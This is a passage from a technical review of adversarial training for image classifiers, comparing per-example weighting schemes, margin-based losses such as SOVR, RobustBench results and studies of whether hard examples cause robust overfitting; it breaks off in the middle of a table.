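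Another problem with the reply is that a robustness figure should measure how well a model withstands an attacker who will use whichever attack works. A defence that holds only against PGD does not protect the model from an attacker who uses a different attack.

GAIRAT's designers did add Carlini–Wagner examples to a version trained with 500,000 extra images. This version builds on robust self-training, which applies TRADES to the enlarged data set. For each image, with β as the strength of the TRADES penalty, the penalty becomes

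$$\beta\Big[\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\mathrm{PGD}}+(1-\omega)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\mathrm{CW}}\Big]$$

The two divergences measure how far the prediction moves under PGD and under Carlini–Wagner. Their coefficients always add up to β, so every image has the same total weight. The number ω, which depends on how close the image is to the boundary, only splits that weight between the two attacks.

This version, listed under GAIRAT's name, reaches 59.64% under AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The score is not evidence for giving near-boundary images more weight, because robust self-training without ω scores 59.53% with the same architecture, and the GAIRAT entry used a slightly smaller perturbation budget (0.031 instead of 8/255).

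### Mild weights on TRADES

MAIL-TRADES provides the strongest evidence for weighting. On the ResNet-18, it gains 2.5 points over TRADES under AutoAttack. This gain is larger than the one under PGD, whereas masking would make it smaller. The standard deviations over five runs are 0.26 and 0.22 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gain.

Its weights vary only mildly, because with a slope of 2 the largest possible weight is about seven times the smallest. For MAIL-AT, which uses a slope of 10, the same ratio exceeds three million. Images that look safe also still contribute fully to the clean loss, which is unweighted.

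Wang and colleagues tried three measures of closeness on each of three training methods. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18.

| Training method | No added weights (%) | GAIRAT's κ (%) | Margin on clean image (%) | Margin on attacked image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.25 | 44.10 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 46.70 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 49.52 | 50.60 |

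Only two of the nine weighted versions beat the unweighted one, and both use TRADES with probability margins. Mild weighting alone is not enough to produce a gain, because the MAIL version of MART uses the same slope and offset as MAIL-TRADES but lowers accuracy by 1.2 points.

The gain also comes with lower clean accuracy, 81.84% for MAIL-TRADES compared with 84.00% for TRADES. The MAIL-TRADES weights probably strengthen the TRADES penalty as a whole. They average 1 over the batch, but they are largest for vulnerable images, where the penalty tends to be largest too. Suppose that half the images have a penalty of 0.5 and a weight of 1.4, and the other half have a penalty of 0.1 and a weight of 0.6. The weights raise the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.38, which is equivalent to raising β from 5 to about 6.3. Since β trades clean accuracy against robustness, the right baseline would be TRADES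 at several values of β, including one that matches MAIL-TRADES on clean accuracy.

With the wide network, the gain nearly disappears. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reaches 53.40% (standard deviation 0.37) and MAIL-TRADES reaches 53.90% (standard deviation 0.22). The half-point gain is not much larger than the spread between runs, and clean accuracy falls by 2.4 points. Kanai and colleagues did not include MAIL-TRADES in their re-run, so its better result on the smaller network still lacks an independent check.

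They tested another mild scheme, entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), which gives extra weight to images on which the network's prediction is spread over many classes. The extra weight is added to a constant 1, so no image can have less than half the average weight. Under AutoAttack, EWAT scored 48.2% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, against 48.0% for equal weights. It was within half a point of equal weights on CIFAR-100 and with the wide network, and two points ahead on SVHN. Weights this mild avoid the collapse seen with GAIRAT, but they make little difference on most of these tests.

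In *MLS-Bench*, the AI model Qwen 3.6 Plus designed a variant of TRADES that multiplies the adversarial terms by one minus the true class's probability under attack. The variant helped on harder problems with many classes but made training on MNIST unstable. It also adds an adversarial cross-entropy term that TRADES lacks, so the weights may not be what caused the gains.

### What the strongest models do

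Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) created the *RobustBench* leaderboard, which ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. They also invite attacks tailored to particular defences, because designers could otherwise adapt their defences to AutoAttack, as others had adapted theirs to PGD. The leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list holds 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

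Methods that treat near-boundary examples specially rank modestly on RobustBench. MART, trained with extra data, has 56.29% robust accuracy, against 59.53% for robust self-training with the same architecture. MMA has 41.44%. Its entry has the same clean accuracy as the network that scored 47.18% in the MMA paper's tests, so the stronger attack appears to have lowered its robust accuracy by almost six points.

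HAT, which limits how far training pushes the boundary outwards, holds up better. With an 18-layer network and a million synthetic images, it reaches 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, compared with 83.53% and 56.66% for another entry with the same network size and number of synthetic images. The gentler side in the dispute over near-boundary examples has the better result here, though mostly in clean accuracy.

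DyART, whose loss favours the smallest distances, ranks 18th with 63.89%. It used a WRN-28-10 and 10 million synthetic images. Other entries with that architecture scored 63.38% with 100 million images from one generator and 67.31% with 20 million from another. The images clearly affect the score so much that DyART's rank is weak evidence about its loss.

In an April 2026 copy of the list, the best model, a very large residual network (WRN-94-16) trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71% robust accuracy. Every model in the top ten either trained on at least 20 million synthetic images or builds on a network that did. The leaderboard records data and architecture but not the weights in the training loss, so some of these models may have used unequal weights, although no paper title in the top ten mentions them. The leading entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list also rely on synthetic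 images, in their case 50 million, and none of GAIRAT, MAIL, MART or MMA appears on that list.

More recently, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) did specify their loss, which was ordinary TRADES with no per-example weights. They reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, and added 50 million images from a diffusion model. They also measured how much each choice mattered, starting from the smaller of their two networks in every row.

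| What changed | From | To | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of generated images | 0 | 90% | 56.9 → 73.8 | PGD-40 |
| Training length | 2,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs | 71.3 → 72.5 | AutoAttack |
| Network size | Base | Large | 71.3 → 72.2 | AutoAttack |
| Size and length together | Base, 2,000 epochs | Large, 10,000 epochs | 71.3 → 75.0 | AutoAttack |
| TRADES penalty β | 2 | 6 | between 70.7 and 71.3 | AutoAttack |

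Generated images added 17 points of robust accuracy, and a larger model and longer training added almost four more. Adjusting β, which alters the balance of the whole loss, changed robust accuracy by less than one point. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the 17-point gain may overstate the benefit for other networks. But convolutional networks show a similar gap on RobustBench, where a WRN-70-16 trained without extra data has 57.14% robust accuracy and one trained with 50 million synthetic images has 70.69%. Their training also differs in other ways.

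*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network that does not use adversarial training. The network uses randomness when it classifies, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws, and the result is not directly comparable with the others.

Researchers still study per-example weights for training small networks from large ones, as in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. For the strongest models, the evidence shows that such weights are unnecessary, not that they would fail. Adding MAIL-TRADES's weights to the recipe of Wu and colleagues would test this directly. It would also test the capacity argument, since a network that sees 50 million different images has much less opportunity to memorise the safe ones and more need for guidance about which images matter.

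## What weighting does to margins, and changing the loss instead

Networks trained with GAIRAT's or MAIL's weights are less robust under AutoAttack than networks trained with equal weights. In an early 2022 version of their paper on one-vs-the-rest loss, Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the logits and found that the weights lowered the margins of safe examples without raising those of vulnerable ones. They proposed giving vulnerable examples a different loss instead of a heavier weight.

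### Two peaks or one

Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, attacked all 50,000 training images at the end of training and plotted the logit margins. With equal weights, the histogram has two peaks, one near zero and one at a clearly positive margin. They interpret these peaks as images close to the decision boundary and images far from it. With GAIRAT, MAIL, MART or MMA, the margins form a sharper peak around zero.

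The table gives the average logit margin of the attacked training images. It includes EWAT, which weights examples by entropy, and SOVR, the method Kanai and colleagues propose.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.66 | 6.96 | 7.55 |
| MART | 3.46 | 5.65 | 8.08 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 2.73 | 4.31 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 0.72 | 3.91 |
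| MAIL | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 5.69 | 9.32 |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 8.56 | 7.59 |

Safe images lose margin when they get little weight, as expected, but the vulnerable images, which get most of the weight, don't gain any. Probability margins would largely hide this pattern. With two classes, logit margins of 3 and 6 become probability margins of 0.905 and 0.995, so the far peak and much of the space between the peaks fall within a narrow band near 1.

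A network with small logit margins is not necessarily fragile, because the margins also depend on the scale of the logits. EWAT's average margin on CIFAR-10 is more than a third below that of equal weights, yet the two are about equally robust under AutoAttack. TRADES's margin distribution has a single peak with the ResNet-18 and two close peaks with a wide network, and TRADES is slightly more robust than equal-weight training. Equal-weight training does not always end with two peaks either, since on SVHN the two present at epoch 100 had merged by epoch 200.

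### Margin relative to sensitivity

Kanai and colleagues therefore combine the margin with a measure of how fast the logits can change. Let L<sub>k</sub>, the Lipschitz constant of logit k, be the most that logit can change per unit of change to the input, measured by the largest pixel change. An attack within the budget can lower the true logit by at most εL<sub>y</sub> and raise a rival by at most εL<sub>k</sub>. A correctly classified image with clean logit margin m is therefore safe whenever

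$$m>\varepsilon\,\big(\max_k L_k+L_y\big)$$

They call a correctly classified image that fails this condition "potentially misclassified". The maximum runs over all classes because the wrong class with the highest logit may not be the one whose logit rises fastest. With ε = 8/255, L<sub>y</sub> = 20 and a maximum of 30, an image needs a margin above 1.57 to meet the condition. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both sides by ten, so the condition does not depend on the scale of the logits.

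Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for deep networks, so Kanai and colleagues instead use the size of each logit's gradient at the image, which can never exceed the constant. They then measure the share of training images that the network misclassifies or that fail the condition. GAIRAT has the largest share, MAIL has a similar one, and all four weighted or adaptive methods have larger shares than equal weights. SOVR has the smallest share in every setting.

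This count could be wrong in either direction. A logit may change faster nearby than at the image, so some images that pass are vulnerable. The condition also adds together the worst-case changes in two logits, although a single perturbation would have to cause both, so some images that fail are safe. Still, the count is better evidence than the histograms that the weighted networks are more fragile, because a change of scale cannot produce this result.

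### The one-vs-the-rest loss

The obvious remedy would be to train on the logit margin itself. Kanai and colleagues reject this because the margin ignores every rival but the strongest, and because minimising it need not give the classifier with the fewest errors even with unlimited data. The one-vs-the-rest loss, or OVR, avoids both problems. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

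$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, whereas the OVR loss compares each logit with zero. The OVR loss is small only when the true class's logit is well above zero and all the others are well below zero.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0 and the other two classes have logits of 0.8 and −1.0. The cross-entropy loss is −1 + log(2.72 + 2.23 + 0.37) = 0.67. The OVR loss is 0.31 + 1.17 + 0.31, which comes to 1.80 when the terms are added before rounding. The next table also gives the slopes, which determine how a gradient step changes the logits.

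| Quantity | Cross-entropy | OVR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 1.80 |
| Upward pull on the true logit | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Downward push on the strongest rival | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Combined push on the margin | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Training follows the slope of a loss, not its size, so although OVR is 2.7 times as large as cross-entropy here, it pushes the margin up only about 6% harder. Kanai and colleagues prove that OVR is never smaller than cross-entropy, find it about four times as large for random logits and ten classes, and expect it to penalise small margins more strongly for that reason.

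SOVR, short for switching one-vs-the-rest loss, uses OVR for some images only. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run PGD on every image in the batch, using cross-entropy as usual.
2. Compute the logit margin of each attacked image.
3. Assign OVR, multiplied by a constant λ, to the M% of images with the smallest margins, and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest.
4. Update the network on the average of these losses.

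The only extra computation is ranking the margins. Kanai and colleagues switched losses instead of using a gradual weight because the two peaks suggested two kinds of image.

The constant λ affects how much influence SOVR gives to vulnerable images. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 2022 version set M to 50 and λ to 0.25. At that λ, OVR pushes up the margin in the example with a strength of 0.24, compared with 0.91 for cross-entropy. So SOVR at first gives a vulnerable image less influence than equal weighting does.

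### Why the margin tends to double

The benefit of OVR appears later, when margins are large. Kanai and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with one example whose logits all start at zero. They assume the gradient moves the logits freely, whereas in a real network it changes parameters that all the examples share.

Under OVR, the true logit rises exactly as fast as the others fall. With K classes and a weight w on the loss, the margin m grows as

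$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{2w}{1+e^{m/2}}\;\;\text{(OVR)},\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{wK}{K-1+e^{m}}\;\;\text{(cross-entropy)}$$

For large margins, the push from cross-entropy shrinks like e<sup>−m</sup> and the push from OVR only like e<sup>−m/2</sup>. The margin therefore grows like 2 log(wt) under OVR and like log(wKt) under cross-entropy, and the ratio of the two tends to 2. The weights cannot change this limit, because each adds only a constant to a logarithm that keeps growing. Solving the equations for ten classes gives these margins:

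| Training time t | Cross-entropy, w = 1 | Cross-entropy, w = 10 | OVR, w = 1 | OVR, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.15 | 6.85 | 4.35 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 6.85 | 9.20 | 9.14 | 6.26 |
| 1,000 | 9.20 | 11.51 | 13.80 | 11.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.12 | 18.42 | 27.63 | 24.86 |

In this model, a tenfold weight raises the margin by only about 2.3 in the long run. It also keeps cross-entropy's margin larger than OVR's until about t = 100. With equal weights, OVR's margin is still only 1.7 times cross-entropy's at t = 1,000,000. Cross-entropy keeps its early lead for longer when there are more classes, and Kanai and colleagues saw such a lead at the start of training on CIFAR-100.

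They also tested the prediction in real adversarial training, using either OVR or cross-entropy for every image. At the last epoch, the average margin under OVR was 1.87 times that under cross-entropy for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ratio was 1.78 for the wide network, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100. These ratios are close to the theory's prediction, given how much the theory leaves out.

A doubled margin is not a doubled distance to the boundary, however. With two classes and opposite logits,

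$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}(m)=2\log\big(1+e^{-m/2}\big)=2\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(m/2)$$

A network could therefore satisfy OVR by doubling all its logits, without moving the decision boundary. SOVR's larger margins don't seem to come only from larger logits, because its logit gradients would then have grown in proportion, and they were not significantly different from those of equal-weight training.

### Results under attack

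The table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The Carlini–Wagner column uses PGD with that attack's loss.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) | SPSA (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| EWAT | 82.8 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| SOVR | 81.9 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 49.4 |

SOVR is 1.6 points worse than equal weights under PGD-100 and 1.4 points better under AutoAttack, where the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.3 points. Masked gradients would produce the opposite pattern, so the gain is probably real. SOVR also outperforms equal weights by 1.2 points with the wide network, 2.9 on SVHN and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

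TRADES, which gives every example the same coefficient, reaches 48.8% on the same test, only 0.6 points below SOVR. Combining the two gives 49.8%. With a million synthetic images added to the training set, the new loss raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.3% to 60.9%. The loss also helps methods that aim at better generalisation. One of these, adversarial weight perturbation, trains the network to tolerate small changes to its own parameters. In the 2022 version, adding the loss to this method raised robust accuracy from 53.6% to 54.8% on a wide network, with no change in clean accuracy.

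Kanai and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with larger budgets than those used in training. At 12/255, SOVR had 30.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.6% for equal weights, 30.6% for TRADES and 31.9% for the combination.

Tuning may account for part of these gains. SOVR has two extra settings, M and λ, and on CIFAR-10 it used half the learning rate of the other methods. But it matched or beat equal weights at every M and λ that Kanai and colleagues tried, so the gain does not depend on one particular combination.

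The best M was 40%. At 100%, where every image gets OVR, the network overfitted. Raising λ with M held at 40% had a similar effect. Margins on the training images kept growing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, and accuracy under AutoAttack stopped improving. So larger training margins help only up to a point. Li and Spratling (2025) describe many training examples with low vulnerability as having excessively large margins along the direction of the attack.

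It is also unclear which images SOVR helps. Its histogram has a larger far peak than the histogram for equal weights, and Kanai and colleagues infer that vulnerable images moved there from the near peak. But a λ of 0.25 also gives safe images more influence, which could raise their margins and improve the average. Training with cross-entropy on every image, with the loss multiplied by the same λ for the same M% of images, would separate the effect of the new loss from that of the smaller coefficient.

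### Entropy weighting

In *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, Kim, Tack and colleagues explain the failure of the earlier weights differently. They observed that these weights make the network's internal features overlap for attacked images of different classes. More predictions then have high entropy, meaning the probability is spread over several classes, and a targeted attack, which aims at a chosen wrong class, can easily flip them.

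Their method, EWAT, gives these uncertain predictions extra weight. With p<sub>k</sub> for the probability of class k on the attacked image and H̄ for the average entropy in the batch, the coefficient on the cross-entropy of image i is

$$1+\frac{H_i}{\bar H},\qquad H_i=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy does not depend on the true label, so EWAT gives a confidently wrong image no more weight than an equally confident right one. Take a batch of three attacked images whose predictions are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), with the true class first. Their entropies are 0.39, 0.39 and 1.08, and their EWAT coefficients are 1.63, 1.63 and 2.73. GAIRAT and MAIL would give the second image much more weight than the first, so EWAT is closer to the stated aim of concentrating on images near the boundary.

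Entropy is nevertheless an imperfect measure of closeness to the decision boundary. An image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes and nearly zero for the rest is on the boundary and has an entropy of 0.69. An image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a higher entropy, 1.33, even though it is farther from the boundary, with a logit margin of 0.69. Kanai and colleagues prefer the logit margin because it appears directly in a guarantee of safety, and they find that EWAT does not reduce the share of potentially misclassified images.

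High entropy may not be a defect. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) study its role in TRADES and find that models with high entropy can be better at learning robustness. EWAT's own results are inconclusive. It clearly beats equal weights under AutoAttack only on SVHN, where its average margin also rises, so the improvement is consistent with both diagnoses.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* also uses entropy, weighting images by the large network's entropy on adversarial versions crafted against the small network. Low entropy tends to mean that the attack does not transfer to the large network, so the method gives low-entropy images less weight. Entropy is a useful but noisy signal of transfer, ranking a transferable image above a non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

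### Newer losses and another diagnosis

Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, criticise cross-entropy for a different reason, which is that it can be lower for a wrong prediction than for a correct one. With four classes and the true class first, the logits (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give a correct prediction and a cross-entropy of 1.04. The logits (0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5) give a wrong prediction but a cross-entropy of only 0.98, because one wrong class has a very low logit. OVR has the same flaw, with losses of 2.67 and 2.26 for the same two cases.

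Spratling and Schütt's high error margin loss penalises only wrong classes whose logits come within a set margin of the true class's logit, and it concentrates on the largest violations. It gives 0 for the correct prediction and 0.77 for the wrong one. It stops widening the margin once it is wide enough, whereas OVR never does. They report better adversarial robustness than with cross-entropy, but they measure how well a network rejects inputs attacked by AutoAttack, so their scores are not comparable with SOVR's.

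Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, dispute the idea that vulnerable images need more training of any kind. They measured how much a ResNet-18's logits change when its input is perturbed. In a network trained on clean images and tested with random perturbations, the logits changed more for the images it misclassified than for those it classified correctly. In an adversarially trained network tested with PGD-20, they changed less for the misclassified images. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network has over-learned the images it misclassifies and that its decision boundary is in the wrong place.

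That finding is compatible with the margin-based account. If an attack lowers one image's margin from 8 to 5 and another's from 1 to −1, the second margin falls by less, but the second image is the one misclassified. A small change in the logits may therefore mean only that the margin was already small.

The proposed remedy, RPAT, leaves the weights equal and adds a penalty that encourages the logits to change evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. The default version pushes the logits at the midpoint toward the average of the logits at the two ends. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0% for plain adversarial training, but lowered it from 47.6% to 47.5% for TRADES.

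Wang and Liu also compare their method with SOVR, EWAT, GAIRAT and MAIL, but the scores for those four match the ones that Kanai and colleagues published, so the comparison does not independently confirm them. It does show that averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, with the ordinary loss and equal weights, scores about as well as SOVR under AutoAttack. Averaging reaches 49.9% under AutoAttack and 83.5% clean accuracy, against 49.4% and 81.9% for SOVR. With the wide network, SOVR is ahead under AutoAttack, at 53.1% against 52.7% for averaging.

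## Whether hard examples help or harm

Wang and Liu's claim that networks over-learn the images they misclassify is part of a wider dispute about the cause of robust overfitting. GAIRAT's designers blame safe images, which they think outweigh the vulnerable ones. Liu and colleagues blame hard images, as do Lee and colleagues in a 2025 study in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Both groups think the network can fit such images only by memorising them. The first explanation implies that hard images should count for more in training, and the second that they should count for less.

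### How the studies rank images

Liu and colleagues define an image's difficulty by its rank within the training set:

$$d(x)=\mathrm{P}\big(\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{P}\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here L̄ is an image's average adversarial loss over all epochs and x̃ is a training image picked at random. The value of d is near 1 for the hardest images and near 0 for the easiest.

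The ranking is fairly stable. In the first version of their study, Liu and colleagues found that an image's d differed by 0.09 on average between PGD runs, compared with the third expected for unrelated rankings. The ranking depends partly on the attack, since rankings from PGD and from training without attacks differed by 0.17.

Lee and colleagues count errors instead of averaging losses, which should matter little because the two measures correlate at about 0.95 in Liu and colleagues' runs. A bigger difference is that Lee and colleagues' training method counts errors on the clean images, not the attacked ones.

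Neither ranking distinguishes between the reasons for difficulty. An image can be hard because its label is wrong, it is ambiguous, it looks unlike the rest of its class, or it lies close to another class. Liu and colleagues mention margin-based measures of difficulty but do not include a comparison with them.

### Training on easy or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the easiest, the hardest, or a random selection of CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 images each time, 1,000 from each class. When they trained with PGD attacks at 8/255, the random images led to the usual robust overfitting, but the easiest images did not. The network trained on the hardest images did little better than guessing on attacked test images, and neither other optimisers nor training for 600 epochs fixed this. Training on the hardest images without attacks did produce a usable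 classifier.

The result for easy images fits poorly with GAIRAT's design. When a network trains only on easy images, almost all of them are soon safe, yet its robust test accuracy does not fall.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a WRN-28-10 and several budgets. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack that adapts its starting points. The table gives test accuracy after training on 10,000 images, with the same budget for training and testing.

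| Budget | Easiest, clean (%) | Easiest, robust (%) | Hardest, clean (%) | Hardest, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.46 | – | 77.60 | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 | 62.00 | 45.47 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 51.51 | 32.17 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 39.56 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Without attacks, the network learns almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest. It could not do so if most of the hardest images had wrong labels, so most of them must be labeled correctly. As the attack budget grows, training on the hardest images alone becomes nearly useless, and at 8/255 it gives robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

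Hard images may still be useful when mixed with easier ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting with the easiest 10,000 images and adding harder ones in steps until they had all 50,000. The extra images raised robust test accuracy only if training stopped early, and networks with more data were not necessarily better at the end of training. So hard images seem to help for part of training and do harm later.

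### The images that become safe late

To see when the damage starts, Liu and colleagues trained on the full set, divided it into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the loss of four of them. The easiest group's loss fell early. The harder groups caught up late in training, as robust test error rose. Lee and colleagues saw a similar but sharper change when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change.

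GAIRAT's account is based on the jump in the number of safe images when the learning rate drops. But if accuracy on the easiest images stays the same, the newly safe images must be harder ones that the network has just learnt. The rival accounts may therefore describe the same event, because a memorised image counts as safe by GAIRAT's κ but as hard in the difficulty rankings, which cover all of training.

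Another piece of apparent support for GAIRAT's side is ambiguous in the same way. Lee and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that prevents overfitting to examples with small losses. Small losses suggest easy examples, but a hard image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing how large those examples' losses were earlier in training.

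An experiment by Lee and colleagues separates the two causes better. They trained a network on the 10,000 hardest images plus 10,000 random ones until the learning rate dropped, then continued with all 20,000 images, only the random ones, or only the hard ones. Robust test accuracy fell in both runs that kept the hard images and rose in the run that removed them. The runs differed only in the images used after the learning rate dropped, so this is good evidence that fitting hard images causes at least part of the fall. But the hard images made up half of the initial training set, so their effect is probably smaller in ordinary training.

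### Why attacks make hard examples harder

Lee and colleagues prove that an attack widens the gap between hard and easy examples. They consider a linear classifier with weights of length 1 and two correctly classified examples, at distances d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> from the boundary. The nearer one, at d<sub>1</sub>, is the hard example. Each example's gradient has a size of 1 − p times the length of the input, and they assume that all inputs have about the same length. An attack of size ε brings both examples closer to the boundary by ε, so the gap between their pulls changes from

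$$\sigma(-d_1)-\sigma(-d_2)\quad\text{to}\quad\sigma(\varepsilon-d_1)-\sigma(\varepsilon-d_2)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. The theorem states that the gap is larger under attack whenever ε is below the average of the two distances. With distances of 1 and 4, the numbers are as follows.

| Attack size ε | Pull of hard example | Pull of easy example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
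| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Beyond 2.5, the average of the distances, the gap narrows again because the attack starts to threaten the easy example too. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues measured the size of the network's prediction errors, which approximates the size of the gradient. Raising the budget from 0 to 8/255 made the errors considerably larger for the 10,000 hardest images but barely changed them for the 10,000 easiest.

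This theorem describes how strongly an example influences training, not whether that influence is harmful. It is therefore compatible with GAIRAT, which is designed to give near-boundary examples more influence. The theorem also covers only correctly classified examples.

Lee and colleagues use a second model to argue that hard examples do harm. In this model, normal examples have one strong feature that survives the attack and many weak ones that do not. Instead of the strong feature, hard examples have a "memorisation feature", which is strong on the training examples and weak on new ones. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the strong feature and the memorisation feature weights in the ratio m to n, and they prove that robust accuracy falls as n grows.

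This result follows largely from the assumptions, under which hard examples contain nothing robust to learn. The proof is also weak because it assumes that the score contains a nonzero constant b. Normal test examples have a memorisation feature of zero, so adding hard examples affects their scores only by shrinking the weight on the strong feature, for instance from 1 to 0.97 with 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples. Shrinking that weight changes no prediction unless b is nonzero, but the two classes are mirror images of each other and nothing in the data justifies such a constant.

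### Two meanings of "hard" in one theory

Liu and colleagues prove their linear result for a mixture of Gaussian clusters. In component k, the centres of the two classes lie at distance r<sub>k</sub> on either side of the origin, so a small r<sub>k</sub> means hard examples. If a classifier trains on component l alone, its expected robust error on the whole mixture is

$$R=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

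where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of component k and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The factor g(r<sub>l</sub>) measures how well the learned direction matches the true one, and it grows with r<sub>l</sub>. When the centres are close together, the noise is large compared with the difference between the classes, and the classifier learns a worse direction.

Suppose every test example has r = 2, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.6 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 11.5%. Under an attack with ε = 0.5, they are 9.7% and 24.2%, so the gap grows from about 8 percentage points to about 15.

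Every label in this model is correct, yet examples can still be poor training data simply because their classes are close together. This counts against the idea that examples near the boundary are the most informative. But the theorem compares training on hard examples with training on the same number of easy ones, and does not cover adding hard examples to easy ones. It also requires far more input dimensions than examples, with more than 930,000 needed for 10,000 examples. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072.

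For general networks, Liu and colleagues use a different notion of difficulty. They derive a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound grows with

$$\gamma=\sigma_l^2+h^2-C$$

C is the mean squared error on the attacked training data, and h measures how much the output varies within the budget. The term σ<sub>l</sub>² represents difficulty as the variance of the label given the image. With labels of +1 and −1, if a share q of identical-looking images has the opposite label, this variance is 4q(1 − q). It is 0.19 when 5% of the labels disagree and 0.84 when 30% do. If the image determines the label, the variance is zero, however close the image is to the boundary.

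In this theorem, hard examples are ambiguous or mislabelled, whereas in the linear theorem they are close to the other class. The mechanism is plausible because a network that fits conflicting labels on similar images has to change its output steeply between them, and an attacker can exploit those steep changes.

Liu and colleagues also estimated upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of their trained networks. At 8/255, the estimates were about 0.15 million for the network trained on the easiest 10,000 images, 0.94 million for the one trained on random images and 5.7 million for the one trained on the hardest. This is the expected order, but the theorem is about a lower bound on the constant, and a network can also have a large Lipschitz constant just because its logits are large.

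### Removing images and shuffling labels

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether hard images harm a network by removing them. They trained one WRN-28-10 at 8/255 on all of CIFAR-10, one without the 10,000 easiest images, and one without the 10,000 hardest.

| Images removed | Clean (%) | Robust, A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

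Removing hard images, a fifth of the training data, made the network 1.6 points more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing easy images lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points, when it should have raised it if easy images were keeping the network from learning from the others.

In further runs, Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose until they had removed about 20% of the images, then declined. The best share to remove also changed with the budget, so a trainer cannot set it in advance.

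Lee and colleagues also tested for memorisation. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% when those images were in the training set, and was 0% when they were not. The network did well on the 5,000 easiest images even without having seen them. The 0% is less striking because the hardest images were chosen for being misclassified throughout training, so a network that never trains on them will probably misclassify them too.

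Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels and trained for 200 epochs. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82 | 50.25 | 46.07 |
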